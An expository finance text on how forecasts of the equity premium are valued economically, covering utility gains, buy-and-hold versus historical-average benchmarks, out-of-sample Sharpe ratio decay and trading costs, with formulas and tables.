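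$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{S^2+R^2}{1-R^2}$$

The difference between the two is close to $R^2/\gamma$ when $R^2$ and $S$ are small, a proportional increase of about $R^2/S^2$ over what the first investor earns. An R² should therefore be compared with the market's squared Sharpe ratio rather than with 100%.

A monthly R² of 0.5% is large compared with the squared monthly Sharpe ratio of US stocks since 1871, which is about 1.2% (0.108 squared). For an investor with a risk aversion of three, using a forecast with that R² raises the average return above bills from 4.7% to 6.7% a year. By the same calculation, a monthly R² of 5% would raise it to 26%. Campbell and Thompson conclude that investors should suspect regressions with a high R² of being spurious, because the profits they imply are too large to believe.

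The extra 2% a year is not all gain, because the better-informed investor also takes more risk. To find the fee that the forecast is worth, suppose that the variance $\sigma^2$ is constant and that the investor acts on a forecast $\hat r_t$. The return minus the penalty for risk is then

$$w_t r_{t+1} - \frac{\gamma}{2}w_t^2\sigma^2 = \frac{r_{t+1}^2 - (r_{t+1}-\hat r_t)^2}{2\gamma\sigma^2}$$

The first term on the right is the same for every forecast, so one forecast is worth more than another exactly when its squared errors are smaller. An investor would pay a monthly fee of about $R^2_{OS}/(2\gamma)$ to switch from the historical average. For an R² of 0.5% and a risk aversion of three, this is 1.0% a year, or half of the extra return.

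Campbell and Thompson's formula assumes that the R² is real and that the investor knows the slope, the average premium and the variance, but in practice an investor has only estimates. By the rough formula used in earlier sections, an estimate of that 1.0% fee would have a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points even with fifty years of monthly forecasts.

The formula also assumes that the investor can borrow and sell short without limit. If monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5%, the share in stocks would average 72% in this example, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. If the forecasts are normally distributed, the share would be below zero or above 150% in about one month in nine.

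### How researchers compute a utility gain

Most studies follow a procedure that Campbell and Thompson set out:

1. Each month, divide the forecast premium by the risk aversion, usually three, times an estimate of the variance. Campbell and Thompson estimate the variance from the last five years of monthly returns.
2. Limit the share in stocks to between 0% and 150%, which rules out short selling and heavy borrowing.
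3. At the end of the test, take the average return of the portfolio and subtract $\gamma/2$ times its variance.
4. Do the same for an investor who uses the historical average as the forecast, and subtract.

The utility gain is this result stated per year. The table shows the shares this procedure gives when the historical average is 0.5% a month and a method's forecast is 0.8%.

| Yearly volatility over the last five years (%) | Share in stocks, historical average (%) | Share in stocks, method's forecast (%) |
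|---|---|---|
| 12 | 139 | 150 (222 without the limit) |
| 15 | 89 | 142 |
| 20 | 50 | 80 |

The historical-average investor's share in stocks ranges from 50% to 139% here, although the forecast never changes. The upper limit on the share also hides most of the difference between the two forecasts in calm periods. Campbell and Thompson note that the limit reduces their measured gains, because an investor who already holds the maximum cannot act on good news about the premium.

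### Buy-and-hold as the benchmark

Löffler (2021), in *Equity Premium Forecasts Tend to Perform Worse Against a Buy-and-Hold Benchmark*, compared investing on forecasts with keeping 100% in stocks all the time. For the main test case, Löffler replicated the averaged forecasts of Rapach and colleagues for 1965–2005. The p-values for the utility gains come from the first of Löffler's two tests.

| Forecast | Compared with | Utility gain, % a year (p-value) | Difference in Sharpe ratio (p-value) |
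|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 forecasts | Historical-average strategy | 2.39 (0.012) | 0.090 (0.038) |
| Mean of 15 forecasts | Buy-and-hold | −0.14 (0.851) | 0.002 (0.967) |
| Weighted by past accuracy | Historical-average strategy | 2.64 (0.022) | 0.102 (0.064) |
| Weighted by past accuracy | Buy-and-hold | 0.11 (0.905) | 0.014 (0.791) |

The gains over the historical-average strategy are about as large as the forecasts' accuracy suggests. In Elliott and colleagues' similar test, the mean forecast had a quarterly R² of 2.99%, which, by the rule above, is worth a fee of 2.0% a year. But buy-and-hold also beat the historical-average strategy, by about 2.5% a year, without using any forecast.

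The p-values in the table imply standard errors of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points for the comparison with buy-and-hold. A true advantage of more than 2% a year is therefore unlikely, but the test cannot rule out a 1% advantage.

Löffler also replicated a 2016 study by Rapach, Matthew Ringgenberg and Zhou, who forecast monthly returns from short interest alone. For 1990–2014, the utility gain was 4.17% a year over the historical-average strategy and 2.46% over buy-and-hold. The original study concluded that the forecast "easily outperforms" buy-and-hold, but the 2.46% estimate has a p-value of 0.235 and is compatible with no advantage as well as with one of 6% a year.

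To check whether buy-and-hold was just lucky in these two periods, Löffler took every 50-year sample between 1926 and 2020, used the first 20 years to start the historical average, and compared the two benchmarks over the other 30. Buy-and-hold had the higher utility in 84.1% of the samples and the higher Sharpe ratio in 92.2%. It also did better in more than three quarters of the samples with a risk aversion of five, a longer initial period, or a constant variance instead of the five-year estimate.

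These percentages overstate the evidence because the samples overlap almost completely. The 30-year test periods all fall within 1946–2020, and only two could fit in that span without overlapping. Löffler's more useful observation is that buy-and-hold was already ahead ten years into each replicated study's test period, so an investor could have noticed at the time.

There are reasonable arguments for both benchmarks. The historical-average strategy uses the same variance estimate and limits as the forecasting strategy, so any difference in their performance should come from the forecast. It also accounts for risk aversion, whereas buy-and-hold does not and can be much too risky or too cautious for a particular investor. Comparing Sharpe ratios removes this objection, since every constant mix of stocks and bills has the same Sharpe ratio.

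Constant mixes are also closer to what investors do. Financial advisers often recommend them, and the American Balanced Fund, one of the largest US funds of its kind, reported between 55% and 74% in stocks throughout 2003–2020. In Löffler's replication of the short-interest study, the historical-average strategy's share in stocks ranged from 36% to 150%. Löffler recommends reporting both benchmarks. Buy-and-hold is more relevant to whether forecasting would have benefited investors, because few of them would have followed the historical-average strategy.

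### Forecasts that are merely too high

The limits on the stock share can make a bad forecast look skilful. Löffler constructed such a forecast by adding a constant to the historical average in the short-interest study's data. Any constant of at least 0.81% a month produced a utility gain of 1.39% a year over the historical-average strategy.

The forecast contains no information about timing. It is so high that the investor always holds the maximum of 150% in stocks, in a period when stocks did well. Without the limit, a larger constant would lead to larger positions and eventually to ruinous risk. The problem is clear from measures of accuracy. If the historical average was right on average and monthly returns had a variance of 18, as in Clark and West's simulations, the inflated forecast would have an out-of-sample R² of about −3.6%.

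Errors in the variance estimate can also produce a utility gain without forecasting skill. When the estimate is too high, the strategy invests too little in stocks, and a return forecast that is also too high offsets the mistake. A utility gain is therefore only convincing evidence of skill if the forecasts were also more accurate. Comparing the strategy with a fixed stock allocation of the same average size would also help, because it removes the gain from holding more in stocks.

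### Does a signal have to beat the market?

*Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* argues the opposite, that beating buy-and-hold is too strict a test, because an investor can own the market and add a timing strategy to it. The relevant measure is then the strategy's alpha, the part of its average return that its market exposure does not explain.

The paper tests whether an investor could have profited from the 46 predictors of Goyal and colleagues, using portfolios that ignore the estimated size of the slope. Each portfolio buys the market when its predictor is above its past average and sells when it is below, or does the reverse if that worked better in the past. The position is proportional to the predictor's distance from its average. Each portfolio targets a constant volatility of 5% a month, and its position is limited to three times the investor's wealth in either direction.

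From 1946 to 2024, the average alpha was 0.11% a month with a t-statistic of 4.4, although most of the predictors had a negative out-of-sample R² against the historical average. The two results differ partly because the R² penalises forecasts that are too large, while trading profits and the Clark–West test do not.

The portfolios also earned significant returns that strategies based on the regression forecasts could not explain, but the reverse was not true. Regression slopes are noisiest early on, when there are few data, so an investor who takes them at face value makes the largest bets then. Fixing the size of the bets in advance avoids this, much as equal weights do in forecast combination.

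The next table shows the average return minus the penalty for risk, in percent a month, for three investors from 1946 to 2024. The third investor follows the historical-average strategy and adds to it the average of the 46 timing portfolios, adjusted to have little exposure to the market.

| Risk aversion | 100% in stocks | Historical-average strategy | Historical average plus timing |
|---|---|---|---|
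| 1 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

By timing the market, an investor with a risk aversion of three would have gained 0.12% a month, or about 1.4% a year, over the historical-average strategy, but only 0.03% a month over buy-and-hold. The paper fairly responds that the investor could also have combined the timing portfolios with a fixed holding of stocks, where the gain should have been about as large as over the historical average.

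The argument does less for the averaged forecasts in Löffler's replication. Two strategies with the same Sharpe ratio $S$ and a correlation of $\rho$ have a best combined Sharpe ratio of

$$S\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

If the market and the forecasting strategy both had a Sharpe ratio of 0.40 and their correlation was 0.9, combining them would raise the ratio only to 0.41. A strategy that mostly holds stocks is therefore not of much use to someone who already owns them unless its Sharpe ratio is clearly higher than the market's.

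Hindsight is a bigger problem for the timing portfolios, because an investor in 1946 did not have the list of 46 predictors. The alphas were slightly higher in the years before the original studies' samples than during them, which is good evidence that the predictors were not found just by luck. After publication, however, the average alpha was close to zero, so an investor who waited for academics to identify the predictors would not have gained from them.

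### How Sharpe ratios fall out of sample

Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio in past data, which is too high if the slopes were estimated from the same data. Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan (2025), in *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models*, calculated the size of this bias. They assume that returns depend linearly on $p$ independent predictors, and that the investor estimates the slopes by least squares from $T$ observations and takes a position proportional to the forecast.

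For a single asset, let $s$ be the total signal divided by the noise variance. In suitable units, the average profit is $s + p/T$ in-sample but only $s$ out of sample. The additional $p/T$ comes from fitting the noise in the estimation data, and it is the same quantity that least squares loses in forecast accuracy. Estimation error also makes the positions more erratic, so the Sharpe ratio out of sample is approximately

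$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{2s^2 + \dfrac{T}{T-p-1}\,s + \dfrac{p}{T-p-1}}}$$

The table applies the formulas of Jacquier and colleagues to the running example, with 240 months of data and a total signal of 0.03. An investor who knew the true slopes would have a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.58 from timing alone.

| Predictors sharing the signal | In-sample Sharpe ratio | Out-of-sample Sharpe ratio | Share kept (%) |
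|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 90 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 60 |
| 15 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 33 |
| 30 | 1.23 | 0.25 | 20 |

Adding predictors without adding signal makes the strategy look better in past data and perform worse afterwards. With 15 predictors, the strategy still has a positive Sharpe ratio out of sample, even though its expected out-of-sample R² is −3.2%. The random-feature strategies similarly made money with inaccurate forecasts.

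An investor with a risk aversion of three who took the least-squares forecasts at face value, without limits on the position, would lose the equivalent of about 6% a year relative to the benchmark, because the positions would be far too large. Ridge regression with the best penalty would turn that loss into a gain of 1.9%. With uncorrelated predictors, ridge only scales the positions down, so the Sharpe ratio is the same in both cases. Shrinkage mainly helps investors decide how much to bet, which they need to know to benefit from a high Sharpe ratio.

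Jacquier and colleagues tested their formulas on the 39 monthly predictors in Goyal and colleagues' data. They drew five million random combinations of predictors and periods between 1926 and 2024, ran a kitchen-sink regression on the first part of each period, and traded on it in the second. The average yearly Sharpe ratio was 1.33 in-sample and about 0.6 out of sample, or 46% of the in-sample figure. Their table lists the out-of-sample ratio as 0.18, which appears to be a monthly figure. As the theory predicts, the out-of-sample ratio was a smaller share of the in-sample ratio when there were more predictors, and a larger share when samples were longer and signals stronger.

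The close match between the formula and the out-of-sample results is not a real test, because Jacquier and colleagues chose the strength of the signal for each draw so that the formula would reproduce the strategy's actual out-of-sample Sharpe ratio. The in-sample figures are more informative. The formula gave 1.16, compared with 1.21 in the data when calculated the same way.

A Sharpe ratio of 0.6 also does not show that the predictors were useful. The regressions include an intercept, so the strategies tend to own stocks and earn the average premium. Campbell and Thompson report an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.37 for the market alone, and dividing returns by their recent volatility, as Jacquier and colleagues do, could raise it somewhat. There are millions of draws, but they all reuse the same century of returns and the same published predictors.

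Their other application shows the benefit of restricting the slopes. For 12 commodity futures, they compared a regression with 444 coefficients to one that used the same three coefficients for every commodity. In actual data, the large model's Sharpe ratio was 3.6 in sample but only 0.3 out of sample, while the small model's fell from 0.7 to 0.5.

### Trading costs

The utility gains above exclude trading costs. Campbell and Thompson left these costs out because the best strategy becomes complicated when trading is expensive. They argue that a gain of half a percent a year, which was common in their results, would cover substantial additional costs, and that the historical-average strategy also requires trading. Buy-and-hold requires almost no trading, so costs make it even harder to beat.

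The effect of trading costs depends mainly on how quickly the forecasts change. In the earlier example, a monthly R² of 0.5% was worth 1.0% a year, and the share in stocks had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. The table shows what the trading would cost, ignoring the limits on the share in stocks and the small trades needed to rebalance after price changes.

| Monthly autocorrelation of the forecast | Stocks traded per year, % of wealth | Yearly cost at 0.1% per trade (%) | Yearly cost at 1% per trade (%) |
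|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 640 | 0.6 | 6.4 |

Valuation ratios and interest rates change slowly, so forecasts based on them would lose little of their value to trading costs at today's low levels. A forecast based on last month's return would lose more than half. Trading individual stocks on fast-moving signals is much more expensive, and costs eliminated the profit in one of Li and colleagues' tests.

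Trading costs were also higher when the forecasts worked best. A large part of the gains from averaging came before 1976. US brokers charged fixed commissions until May 1975, and S&P 500 futures, which let investors change their exposure to the whole market cheaply, did not exist until 1982. At a cost of 1% per trade, even a slow-moving forecast would have lost nearly all of its 1.0% advantage over the historical average.
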